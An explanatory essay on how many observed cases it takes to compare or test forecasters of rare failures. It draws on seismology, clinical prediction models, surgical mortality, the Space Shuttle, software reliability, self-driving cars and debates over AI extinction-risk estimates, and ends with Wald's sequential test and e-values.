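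Their Clopper–Pearson intervals use exact binomial probabilities instead of the normal curve. The lower end is the event rate at which a count at least as high as the observed one would occur 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which a count at least as low would occur equally often. The score difference depends only on the number of active cells, so an interval for the rate converts directly into an interval for the difference.

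Suppose twelve cells have an earthquake. The interval for the rate then runs from about 6.2 to 21 per 10,000. The Brier break-even rate is 6.7 per 10,000, which lies inside the interval, so the Brier score gives no preference. The log score's break-even rate is 6.1, just outside it, so under the log score the higher forecast wins. These are the chances of each result:

| Correct forecast | Score | No preference | Prefers the correct forecast | Prefers the wrong one |
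|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | Brier | 79% | 21% | 0.05% |
| 0.001 | Log | 70% | 30% | 0.05% |
| 0.00033 | Either | 85% | 15% | under 0.1% |

Ten thousand cases are therefore not enough to reliably tell which of two forecasts is better, even when they differ by a factor of three. The method almost never favors the wrong forecast, but its result is usually inconclusive. The lower forecast can win only if at most one cell is active. Even when that forecast is exactly right, its chance of winning is 15%, though the normal approximation would have put it at about 45%. For an 80% chance of confirming the higher forecast under the Brier score, the seismologists would need five to six times as many cells.

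Serafini and colleagues recommend checking whether the forecasts can be distinguished before looking at the observations, which takes only the forecasts, the number of cases and an assumption about the true rate. Suppose one judge gives each of the forty AI systems a 2.5% chance of failure and another says 5%. The check would show in advance that forty cases are very unlikely to separate them. With the same exact intervals and the Brier score, no result could favour the judge who says 2.5%, not even a record without failures. The result would favour the judge who says 5% only if at least five systems failed, which would happen about 5% of the time if that judge is right.

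The exact method no longer works when forecasts give different cells different probabilities, as real forecasts do. Serafini and colleagues tested the usual normal-curve intervals on simulated earthquakes, using a five-year forecast for Italy with 8,993 cells. For the log score, the 95% intervals contained the true difference between 88% and 96% of the time, which they consider usable. For the Brier score, the intervals were too narrow or too wide depending on how far apart the forecasts were, and they advise against using them.

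An improper score can favour a wrong forecast over the correct one. Seismologists had been ranking forecasts with a "parimutuel gambling" score, which treats each forecast as a bet against the others and rewards it for giving a higher-than-average probability to what happens. When two forecasts are each scored against a common reference forecast that is much too high, the score favours the lower of the two, because low forecasts do well in cells where nothing happens, and those are more than 99% of the total. In the contest with 10,000 cells and a reference of 0.005, the score in 33% of cases picked the forecast that was three times too low, and it almost never picked the correct one.

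Larger errors can show up with very few events. *Evaluating Neural Probabilistic Forecasts of Sparse Earthquake Counts* (Igilik, 2026) examined forecasts of weekly earthquake counts in cells across the Tian Shan and Pamir mountains in Central Asia. Only 6 of 2,448 cell-weeks had three or more earthquakes, while a standard aftershock model had forecast 0.72. The forecast was too low by a factor of about eight, so six events were enough for an exact test to detect the error (p = 0.00009).

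A small difference was much harder to establish in the same study. A neural network scored 3.4% better than a simpler model on a measure related to the log score, but the whole advantage came from one cell-week out of 4,420. Without that cell-week, the network scored 0.7% worse. Igilik withdrew or corrected several of the more favourable conclusions reported in an earlier version of the paper.

### The 100-event guideline in medicine

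When medical researchers check whether a model that predicts patients' risks works on new patients, many follow a rule of thumb that they need at least 100 patients who have the outcome and at least 100 who don't.

The rule goes back to Vergouwe, Steyerberg and colleagues (2005), in *Substantial effective sample sizes were required for external validation studies*. They used a model that predicted whether the masses remaining in men treated for testicular cancer that had spread contained only benign tissue. By their calculations, it took 111 events to detect, with 80% power, that the model's predictions were 1.5 times too high on the odds scale. The c-statistic, which measures discrimination, is the chance that a patient who has the outcome got a higher prediction than one who doesn't, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Detecting a fall in it from 0.83 to 0.73 took between 81 and 106 events.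 Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, later tested six published models by resampling a large dataset, and recommended at least 100 events and ideally 200 or more.

It is mostly a coincidence that the rule seems to closely match the 100 events it takes to expose a judge who states half the true rate. Vergouwe and colleagues tested a model against outcomes, not against a rival, and their outcome wasn't rare. In the data behind the model, 45% of patients had benign tissue, according to *Sample size considerations for external validation studies of prediction models*, an earlier version of the study.

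In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) accept the rule as a starting point but object to applying it to every model. The precision of a check also depends on how common the outcome is, how widely the predictions vary and what the researchers want to measure, so a fixed number can be too small for one model and larger than necessary for another.

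Riley and colleagues' main example is a model that predicts which hospital patients with covid-19 will deteriorate. They simulated 100 studies of 100 patients each, about 43 of whom deteriorated, and assumed that the model was perfectly calibrated. Among patients with a predicted risk of 90%, the observed risk ranged from about 60% to 100% across the studies. Someone who ran only one of these studies could easily have concluded that a perfectly calibrated model was badly wrong. Riley and colleagues calculate that a proper check would take 949 patients, of whom 408 would deteriorate.

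Most of those patients are needed to measure calibration. Snell, Archer and colleagues (2021), in *External validation of clinical prediction models*, show this with a model for diagnosing blood clots in deep veins. Estimating its c-statistic to within about 0.05 either way would take only 85 events, but estimating its calibration slope to within 0.1 either way would take 531. The slope, ideally 1, shows whether the predictions are too extreme or not extreme enough. It is especially hard to measure when a model gives everyone similar risks. In one set of simulations with very similar predictions, even 500 events left an interval more than 1 wide around the slope.

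This probably matters for AI risk judges too. If a judge's estimates always fall between 1% and 3%, an evaluator has very little basis for testing whether the 3% cases are three times as risky as the 1% cases. A hundred events might be enough to show that the judge's average estimate is about right, but could still be too few to test that ratio.

### Why deaths rarely identify a bad surgeon

Rare outcomes also make it hard to judge hospitals by their published death rates after surgery. The comparison is easier in one respect, because the average death rate is known from many thousands of operations elsewhere. An analyst only has to show that a hospital is worse than this average, not decide which of two forecasts is closer to the truth. To have an 80% chance of detecting a hospital with double the average death rate, the analyst needs enough operations to expect about eight deaths at the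 average rate.

Hospitals usually perform too few operations of any one type for death rates to reveal quality. *Surgical Mortality as an Indicator of Hospital Quality* (Dimick, Welch and Birkmeyer, 2004) identified coronary bypass surgery as one of the few that hospitals perform often enough. *Reliability of Surgical Outcomes for Predicting Future Hospital Performance* (Krell, Staiger and Dimick, 2014) likewise reports that surgical results often fall short of the benchmarks for telling hospitals apart, because hospitals have too few patients and too few bad outcomes.

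Individual surgeons have even fewer cases. *Feasibility of Comparing the Results of Pancreatic Resections between Surgeons* pools 21 studies and finds that 3.1% of patients died soon after having part of the pancreas removed. At that rate, it would take about 250 operations to have an 80% chance of detecting a surgeon whose patients die twice as often as average. A surgeon who does 50 a year would take five years to reach that number.

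The review also describes a stricter test that wrongly flags only one surgeon in a thousand. A surgeon with 50 operations would fail it only if their death rate were more than five times the average. Many hospitals perform fewer operations than that. In a study of older Americans on Medicare, *Assessment of variation in 30‐day mortality following cancer surgeries among older adults*, a quarter of hospitals had performed fewer than ten cancer operations in three years. If 3% of patients die on average, an average hospital with ten operations has a 74% chance of recording no deaths, and a hospital with twice that death rate has a 54% chance.

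## What does a record without a single bad outcome prove?

Ten operations without a death don't show that a hospital is good, but they are strong evidence against a death rate of 50%, which would produce such a run only about once in a thousand tries. Many judges of serious AI risks will also have records without a bad outcome, and the same reasoning shows how much those records can support.

### The rule of three

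Suppose *n* independent cases all have the same unknown probability *p* of a bad outcome. The chance that none of them goes wrong is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that still fits a clean record reasonably well, set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

- (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05
- *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
- *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small

This is the rule of three. It gives a 95% upper bound, meaning that at any higher rate, a clean record would come up less than 5% of the time. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended using the rule for more than 30 cases. They were writing for surgeons, some of whom were then claiming no deaths or even no complications in their series of keyhole operations.

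| Clean cases | Exact 95% upper bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 40 | 7.2% | 7.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.3% |

If all forty AI systems from the earlier example had held, the true failure rate could still be 7%, or one system in fourteen.

The rule also limits how strongly a clean record can support one judge over another. Forty clean cases are weak evidence for the always-"safe" judge, who says 0%, over the colleague who says 2.5%, because they are only 2.75 times as probable under the first judge's forecasts. A ratio of 20 to 1 would take about 3/0.025, or 120, clean cases. Nobody can measure discrimination from a clean record either, because it contains no failures to which a judge could have given higher probabilities.

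An upper bound is a worst case, so some analysts also want a best guess. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, suggest 2/(5*n*), which is 1% for forty clean cases. In one of their examples, a hospital changed how it manages sepsis and then had no preventable deaths among 50 patients, when the national rate was 1 in 100. Under the rule of three, the hospital's rate could be as high as 6%. Their formula gives 0.8%, which they see as a sign that the change reduced the risk. But at the national rate, a group of 50 patients would have no preventable deaths 61% of the time, so the hospital has learned very little about whether the change worked.

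### How much the starting belief matters

A 95% upper bound of 7% does not mean that there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 7%. To claim that, an analyst needs a prior, which is a judgment of how plausible each rate was before the cases came in. The analyst then uses Bayes' theorem, multiplying the prior plausibility of each rate *p* by the chance that it would produce the observed record. For *n* cases without a bad outcome, that chance is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

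Here is what forty clean cases do to four different priors:

| Prior | 95% sure beforehand that the rate is below | 95% sure afterwards that it is below |
|---|---|---|
| All rates equally likely (uniform prior) | 95% | 7.0% |
| Jeffreys prior, a standard choice that favours rates near 0% and 100% | 99.4% | 4.7% |
| Uniform, plus 98 earlier clean cases | 3.0% | 2.1% |
| Uniform, plus 998 earlier clean cases | 0.30% | 0.29% |

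The uniform prior happens to give almost the same answer as the rule of three. The analyst in the last row ends up far more confident than the others, but nearly all of that confidence comes from the earlier evidence, not the forty cases. Anyone who doubts that the earlier cases were comparable therefore has reason to doubt the conclusion too.

The first two priors are not neutral, although people often use them to express ignorance. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) warns that when failures are rare or absent, either one can introduce "dangerously optimistic bias" by adding unjustified assumptions. After forty clean cases, the results they give differ by more than two percentage points, though neither prior reflects any knowledge of the systems.

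### The Space Shuttle

NASA's engineers put the risk of losing a Space Shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while its managers put it at 1 in 100,000, according to the physicist Richard Feynman's *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the Challenger accident. If the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for about 300 years and expected to lose only one.

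The first 24 flights all came back. The chance of this was 99.98% on the managers' figure and 0.99²⁴, or 78.6%, on the engineers'. The likelihood ratio was therefore only 1.27 to 1 in the managers' favour. Someone who initially thought the two groups equally likely to be right should have moved from 50% to 56% in favour of the managers.

Challenger broke up on the twenty-fifth shuttle flight, in January 1986. Engineers had put the chance of such a loss at 1 in 100 per flight and managers at 1 in 100,000, so the loss was 1,000 times as likely under the engineers' estimate. Over all 25 flights, the ratio is about 790 to 1 in the engineers' favour. The same observer should now give the managers about a 0.1% chance of being right.

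It would have taken about 300 flights without a failure to favour the managers' estimate over the engineers' by 20 to 1, more than twice as many flights as the Shuttle made. The Brier score again hardly distinguishes between such small probabilities. Over the 25 flights, the managers' average Brier score is 0.0400 and the engineers' is 0.0393, while their average log scores are 0.46 and 0.19 respectively.

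The 25 flights were enough to reject the managers' estimate, which was wrong by a factor of thousands, but not to confirm the engineers' 1 in 100. NASA later used 30 years of flight experience to estimate the actual risk at each stage. According to collectSPACE, a space news site, it put the risk at 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next sixteen. At those rates, the chance of 24 safe returns in a row was only 7%. Yet the full record of 24 returns and one loss is almost as probable at those rates as at 1 in 100 (the ratio is 1.1 to 1), so it is too short to distinguish the two estimates.

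The clean flights did not make the Shuttle much safer either. Hamlin (2011) found in *Shuttle Risk Progression* that the risk had not improved appreciably over the first 25 flights, because NASA had not dealt with its main causes. Large improvements came only after the Challenger and Columbia accidents made those causes obvious.

Feynman objected mainly to how NASA interpreted its own record. On several earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets, which the designers had never intended. Officials noted that the erosion had reached only a third of the depth at which a seal had failed in a test, and called this a safety factor of three. Feynman thought the erosion was a warning that nobody understood the seals, and compared the officials to someone playing Russian roulette who takes comfort from surviving the first shot. Those flights would count as successes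 in a record that shows only whether the crew came home.

Outside the programme, a range safety officer had found 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature designs, and that special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100. A prior based on those rockets would have made a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 look very implausible before the first launch, and 24 successful flights would hardly have changed that.

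### Systems that must almost never fail

Some systems have to be so reliable that no practical test could confirm that they are. For critical equipment on airliners, a common requirement is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. By the rule of three, it would take three billion failure-free hours to support this with 95% confidence. Two 1993 papers examined whether engineers could avoid this problem for software, and both concluded that they could not.

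Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, take a program that has run for *t*₀ hours without failing. They assume that failures arrive at random at a constant rate λ, and start from a prior in which all values of λ are equally likely. After the clean run, the plausibility of each λ is proportional to e^(−λ*t*₀). Averaging the chance of surviving another *t* hours over all values of λ gives

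chance of no failure in the next *t* hours = *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*)

When *t* equals *t*₀, this probability is one half. A program that has run for a thousand hours without failing therefore has an even chance of running for another thousand. To have an even chance of surviving another billion hours, it would first have to run for a billion hours without failing, which is about 114,000 years.

A stronger prior reduces the testing needed, but most of the final confidence then comes from the prior. In another of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, the goal is an even chance of surviving a million hours, and there is time to test for only a thousand. The assessor must start out believing that the chance is 46% for the test to raise it to 50%. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that an assessor who believes in such a system after so short a test must essentially have believed in it beforehand.

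They apply similar reasoning to the argument that a system must be safe because its developers' methods have always worked. If nothing is known beforehand about the success rate, the chance that the next product will succeed after *n* successes out of *n* is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After five safe products this is only 86%, and that assumes the sixth is similar to the first five. The same limit applies to AI developers who rely on the clean record of earlier models, and the similarity assumption is harder to justify for them because each new model is meant to be more capable than the last.

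Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. Testing one copy would take more than a million years on average to produce a single failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

They then check two possible shortcuts. The first is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the falling failure rate. On that trend, testers of one program would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years. The second is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority answer. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But when other researchers ran 27 versions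 of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

A clean record can make this mistake worse. In Butler and Finelli's example, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in ten million hours. A hundred years of testing would have about a 92% chance of turning up no joint failures. An engineer who took this as proof that the versions fail independently would calculate a system failure rate roughly 300 times too low. AI developers who stack safeguards could make the same error, because a jailbreak that gets past one may be more likely to get past the next.

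Faster computers have since made it practical to run enormous numbers of simulated tests. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that this has moved the limits, and point out that they never proposed a fixed one. But they argue that as the statistical doubt shrinks, other doubts become more important, such as whether the test set-up is trustworthy and can detect failures. This applies strongly to AI models. A developer can run a million test conversations, and if none fails, the rule of three would put the failure rate below 3 in a million. That figure covers only conversations like those in the test, and only failures that the graders would notice.

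### Self-driving cars and cautious priors

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation did the best-known calculation of this kind for self-driving cars. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. A self-driving car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death before anyone could say with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe. This is the rule of three again, since 3 divided by the death rate per mile (0.0000000109) is about 275 million.

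Showing that the car is *better* than human drivers takes far longer. If its true death rate were 20% lower, a test at 95% confidence would need about 5 billion miles, with about 43 deaths, to have about a 50% chance of detecting the improvement. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 11 billion miles.

Besides road tests, engineers have evidence from simulations, design reviews and separate safety systems that can stop the car. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, take account of this evidence with a method called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor needs only a partial prior that they can defend, such as "we are 90% confident that the car meets its design goal". Many complete priors fit that statement, and the method uses whichever gives the least favourable conclusion.

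Call the design goal ε, the prior confidence that the car meets it θ, and the death rate that the assessor wants to rule out *p*. After a clean record, the least favourable prior puts all of θ exactly at ε, the worst rate that still meets the goal. It puts the remaining 1 − θ just above *p*, because a car that is only slightly too dangerous is the kind most likely to have a clean record anyway. The confidence that the car is safe enough after *n* clean miles is then

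θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

Setting this to 95% gives *n* ≈ ln(19(1 − θ)/θ)/(*p* − ε). Zhao and colleagues use a goal of 100 times fewer deaths than human drivers cause. The same formula works for the forty AI systems, here with a goal of at most one failure in 1,000:

| Prior confidence that the goal is met | Clean miles to show the car is as safe as a human driver | Failure rate ruled out by forty clean AI systems |
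|---|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million | 12% |
| 50% | 273 million | 7% |
| 90% | 69 million | 2% |

If the assessor starts with even odds that the car meets its design goal, the required mileage is almost the same as RAND's. Starting with 90% confidence cuts it to a quarter, but that reduction is justified only if the 90% was, and the clean miles do little to check it. No amount of clean driving can support a claim that the car is better than its design goal, because the assessor gave no reason to believe anything stronger.

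A single death raises the requirement in the 90% case from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. Under what is now the least favourable prior, a car that meets its goal is so safe that a death would be almost impossible, so the death is very strong evidence that this car doesn't meet it.

A clean record proves less once the software is updated. Suppose a car has driven 69 million clean miles and its maker then updates the software. If the assessor is 99% sure that the new version is no worse, Zhao and colleagues find that it needs another 19 million clean miles. If the assessor is only 80% sure, it needs 170 million, which is more than the old version needed. This is because the assessor had 90% confidence directly in the old version's design, but is only 80% sure that the new one is at least as good. AI developers replace their models every few months, so much of the value of an old model's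 clean record depends on how sure they can be that the new one is no worse.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, stress that a prior is conservative only relative to a particular claim. The worst-case prior for "the failure rate is below 1%" is different from the one for "the next thousand uses will go well", and an assessor who substitutes one for the other can end up too optimistic. Salako and Muhammad also cite earlier work showing that small departures from independence can have a large effect on the results.

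Missing details can also make a record misleading. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that can fail either by missing a danger or by intervening when there is none. If the log records that a failure occurred but not which kind, even an assessor who is trying to be careful can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

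### Can anyone detect an exaggerated tail risk?

So far the worry has been that a clean record makes people too confident. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) raise the opposite concern, that a judge could greatly exaggerate rare risks and never be found out. They argue that governments shouldn't base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction, partly because track records can't show whose estimates to trust.

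Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who forecast two different sets of events. The true probabilities in both sets are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and both forecasters know them exactly. F always states the true probability. G does the same, except that G states 1% whenever the true probability is lower. They estimate that it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of getting the better average score with the log score, and on the order of a trillion with the Brier score. They conclude that systematic overestimation of tail risks is "simply empirically undetectable".

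Let ε be G's floor of 1%. The forecasters differ only on the fraction ε of questions whose true probability is below the floor. On those questions, G's expected penalty is of order ε under the log score and ε² under the Brier score. Averaging over all questions multiplies each penalty by ε, giving ε² and ε³. The variance of the scores is about 0.1, however small ε is. The number of forecasts needed is proportional to the variance divided by the square of the average penalty, so it grows as 1/ε⁴ for the log score and 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score.

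That arithmetic is roughly right, though if anything the log figure is too low. With the constants included, the log score requires about two billion forecasts and the Brier score about two trillion. But the result depends on F and G answering different questions, because almost all of the variance comes from ordinary questions on which both would have given the same forecast.

If they answer the same questions, that noise disappears. On 99% of the questions their forecasts are identical, so the difference in their scores is exactly zero. On the rest, where the true probability *q* is below ε, the formulas for a paired comparison apply with an error of ε − *q*. Averaging over all questions gives:

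| | Average penalty for G | Variance of the paired difference | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | ε³/3 | ε⁴/3 | 8.1/ε² = 81,000 |
| Log score | ε²/4 | ε²/4 | 10.8/ε² = 108,000 |

The last column is 1.645² times the variance, divided by the square of the penalty. Correcting for the lopsided counts of rare events raises the figures to about 100,000 for the Brier score and 140,000 for the log score. (These are for a 95% chance that F is ahead, as in the original argument. To show a statistically significant difference with 80% power would take about twice as many.)

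Pairing therefore cuts the requirement by a factor of more than ten thousand for the log score and about twenty million for the Brier score. Most of the 100,000 questions are unnecessary, because only 1% have a true probability below G's floor. A test of G could use only those 1,000 or so, of which about five would resolve as events.

A thousand low-probability questions is a lot, but forecasting that many is feasible, unlike making a trillion forecasts. Metaculus asks its bots and professionals about a hundred shared questions per contest, so reaching a thousand would take about ten contests made up entirely of low-probability questions.

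Larger exaggerations are easier to catch. Narayanan and Kapoor also describe a forecaster who says 1% when the truth is one in a million. A clean record on about 300 independent questions like that would be enough to expose the error, because it would favour, by 20 to 1, a rival who said one in a million. The number of cases needed here depends on the probability the judge states, not on how far it is from the truth. A judge who says 1 in 10,000 about the same questions is closer to the truth, and it would take about 30,000 clean cases to expose the error. Exaggeration therefore becomes practically undetectable when the stated probability is low enough, but 1% is well above that level.

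### What a better comparison cannot fix

Forecasters can't be tested on a thousand questions like human extinction. In a 2022 tournament described by Narayanan and Kapoor, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Nobody could score these forecasts if humanity went extinct. If humanity is still here in 2100, that will favour the superforecasters by only 0.9962/0.97, or 1.03 to 1, which is almost no evidence of better judgment.

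The paired comparison can only show that a judge exaggerates small risks in general. Using that result to judge an extinction forecast requires assuming that the judge exaggerates extinction risk too. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such habits carry over. They imagine someone very good at forecasting elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Few people would take the announcement seriously, because forecasting elections is too different from forecasting aliens. Correcting the scoring calculation doesn't weaken this objection.

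Molly Hickman, who works at Metaculus, replied that probabilities for unprecedented events are still useful because they are clearer than words such as "negligible", show how opinion changes as news comes in, and commit people to positions that can turn out to be wrong. Hickman gives the example of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, which had no obvious set of comparable cases. Metaculus forecasters put the chance of an invasion by the end of 2022 at 34% in mid-December 2021 and at 70% two weeks before it happened, when some commentators were still predicting no invasion. One event is little evidence of how good the forecasters are, but it does show that people can make useful forecasts without a clear base rate.

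Hickman suggests comparing what the judges expect to happen before a catastrophe. Suppose one person puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million and another puts it at 10%. They may also disagree about nearer events, such as an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day. In Hickman's example, the first person gives this a 1% chance and the second gives it 80%. If the attack happens, the evidence favours the second person by 80 to 1, and if it doesn't, the evidence favours the first by about 5 to 1. Either result would be far more informative than another year without an extinction.

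Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this. They think a good record of forecasting AI milestones is evidence that someone will forecast later milestones well. The remaining disagreement is about whether it is also evidence that the person will judge the risk of extinction well. Someone can be right that AI will soon be able to attack a power grid and still be wrong about whether it will kill everyone, because the second question also depends on what AI systems would try to do and how well people would respond. The cyberattack question is a good test of the two people's views on extinction only if those views are why they disagree about the attack.

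## Can a comparison stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough?

The case counts so far assume that the analyst fixes the number of cases in advance. Judgements about AI often resolve one at a time, so an analyst could compare the judges after each result and stop once one is clearly ahead. Doing this with an ordinary significance test produces far too many false positives. Other tests allow repeated checks, and with them a comparison can end within a few dozen cases if the two judges disagree widely.

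### Why repeated checking misleads

A test at the 5% level keeps its 5% false-positive rate only if the analyst runs it once. Each extra check is another chance for a lucky result to cross the threshold, and an analyst who stops at the first significant result never finds out whether the lead would have lasted. In a 1974 note for doctors, Klim McPherson showed that checking the data ten times raises the false-positive rate from 5% to nearly 20% (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025, *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*). Miller, in *How Not To Run an A/B Test*, gives a rate of 26.1% for a website experiment checked after every observation.

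Collecting more data doesn't solve the problem. The noise in the average shrinks as cases accumulate, but so does the lead needed for significance, so each time the number of cases doubles, there is roughly the same new chance of a false positive. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, point out that someone who never stops checking is certain to get a significant result eventually, even if there is no real difference.

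Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, tested early stopping on simulated forecasters who were equally good. A standard test on 600 forecasts that could stop early after 150, 300 or 450 favoured one particular forecaster 12% of the time instead of 5%. With more stopping points, the rate rose to 15%. They suspect that early stopping is common, partly because people often try a new method on a small part of the data and continue only if it looks promising.

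One remedy is to plan the checks in advance and make each one stricter. McPherson calculated that with ten checks, a threshold of 1.07% for each keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%. This suits clinical trials, where a committee can meet on a schedule. Later versions of the method let the dates vary.

### Wald's test

The statistician Abraham Wald had already found a more direct solution. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action*, describes a rule for adding cases until the evidence is strong enough to choose, with the investigator deciding beforehand what risk of each wrong choice is acceptable. The rule is called the sequential probability ratio test. To compare judges A and B, it works like this:

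1. Take two hypotheses, that A's probabilities are right and that B's are.
2. Choose how strong the evidence must be, for example 20 to 1 in either direction.
3. Start with odds of 1 to 1. After each resolved case, multiply the odds for A by the probability A gave to what happened, divided by the probability B gave to it.
4. Stop and choose A if the odds reach 20 to 1, or B if they reach 1 to 20. Otherwise, wait for the next case.

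The running odds are the likelihood ratio from earlier, updated after each case. If B is right, the test will choose A at most 5% of the time, however often anyone checks the odds. This is because every record that ends the test in A's favour is at least 20 times as probable under A's forecasts as under B's. The total probability of those records is at most 1 under A's forecasts, so it is at most 1/20 under B's.

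Suppose A gives each AI system in a series a 2% chance of failing and B gives each one 10%. Each system that holds multiplies the odds for A by 0.98/0.90, or about 1.09. Each system that fails multiplies them by 0.02/0.10, or one fifth.

| Record | Odds for A | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 36 quiet cases in a row | 21.5 to 1 | A |
| 10 quiet cases | 2.3 to 1 | continue |
| 10 quiet cases and a failure | 0.47 to 1 | continue |
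| 10 quiet cases, a failure and 45 more quiet cases | 21.6 to 1 | A |
| Two failures in the first four cases | about 1 to 21 | B |

So 36 quiet cases in a row are enough to choose A, and one failure along the way raises the number of quiet cases needed by 19.

The average length of the test is easier to estimate by adding logarithms than by multiplying odds. The test stops when the total reaches ln 20, or 2.996, in either direction. A quiet case adds 0.0852 and a failure subtracts 1.609. If A is right, the average change per case is 0.98 × 0.0852 − 0.02 × 1.609 = 0.0513, so the test takes about 2.996/0.0513, or 58, cases. If B is right, the average change is −0.0843, and the test takes about 36 cases.

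These figures are slightly off because the test sometimes picks the wrong judge and a failure usually moves the odds well past 1 to 20. The true averages are about 56 and 39. Run lengths also vary a lot. If A is right, almost half of all runs end at the 36th case, but about 7% last more than 100 cases.

The test wrongly chooses B about 2.7% of the time when A is right, and wrongly chooses A about 4.6% of the time when B is right. A test with a fixed number of cases would need about 104 to match these error rates. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no test with the same error rates needs fewer cases on average than Wald's, whichever of the two hypotheses is true.

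### Wide and narrow disagreements

If A says 1% and B says 2%, each case tells the analyst much less. A quiet case multiplies the odds for A by only 1.01, and a failure halves them. The same division as before gives an average of about 960 cases if A is right and 765 if B is. Here are some other pairs of judges:

| A says | B says | Quiet cases in a row to choose A | Average if A is right | Average if B is right |
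|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 32 | 42 | 21 |
| 2% | 10% | 36 | 58 | 36 |
| 2.5% | 5% | 116 | 375 | 300 |
| 1% | 2% | 296 | 960 | 765 |

A few dozen cases can therefore settle a wide disagreement but not a narrow one. Stopping early saves perhaps half the cases, but the number needed varies by a factor of twenty or more with the size of the disagreement.

All of these numbers are based on the assumption that one of the two judges is exactly right. Suppose A says 2%, B says 10% and the true rate is 5%. The odds then have almost no tendency to move toward either judge, but they still fluctuate, and they will reach one of the thresholds after about 80 cases on average. The test will end in favor of A a little over half the time and B the rest. Either way, the apparent odds will be 20 to 1 for a judge who is wrong by a factor of two or more. The true rate could easily lie between the estimates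 of two extreme judges, so it is worth checking the winner's probabilities against the observed frequency before trusting them.

The cases must also be comparable, with a single failure rate for all of them. If they aren't, the judges can give each case its own probability, and the analyst multiplies the ratios calculated from those probabilities. The test then compares the judges' accuracy over the whole series. Finally, the cases must be independent, because multiplying the ratios for several systems that share a flaw counts the same evidence more than once.

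### Betting against a hypothesis

We can drop the assumption that one judge must be right. Imagine a bettor who doubts B's 10% and starts with one dollar. Before each case, the bettor can bet on either outcome at odds that would be fair if B were right, so a winning dollar returns $1/0.90 on "quiet" and $1/0.10 on "failure". The bettor splits all the money according to A's forecast, 98% on "quiet" and 2% on "failure". A quiet case then multiplies the money by 1.09 and a failure divides it by 5, as in Wald's test.

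If B is right, the bets are fair, and the bettor's money after the next case will on average be unchanged:

0.90 × (0.98/0.90) + 0.10 × (0.02/0.10) = 1

By Ville's inequality, someone who starts with $1 and makes only fair bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of *ever* reaching $20. Reaching $20 is therefore strong evidence that B is wrong, and the bettor may stop at that moment.

The bettor's money is an example of an e-value, a quantity that can't be negative and whose average is at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. The bettor can use any strategy and change it after every case, as long as each bet comes before the result. The test is valid even if A's forecasts are wrong. If the true rate is 5% and the bettor reaches $20, it is still correct to conclude that B's 10% is wrong, though the result doesn't show that A's 2% is right. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory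 adaptive designs* (2026) shows that betting one simple hypothesis against another in this way is the same as Wald's test without the lower threshold.

The method can also test a single judge. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) builds e-values that check whether one forecaster's probabilities match the observed frequencies. In the paper's simulations, the e-values had about as much power as existing tests that don't allow early stopping.

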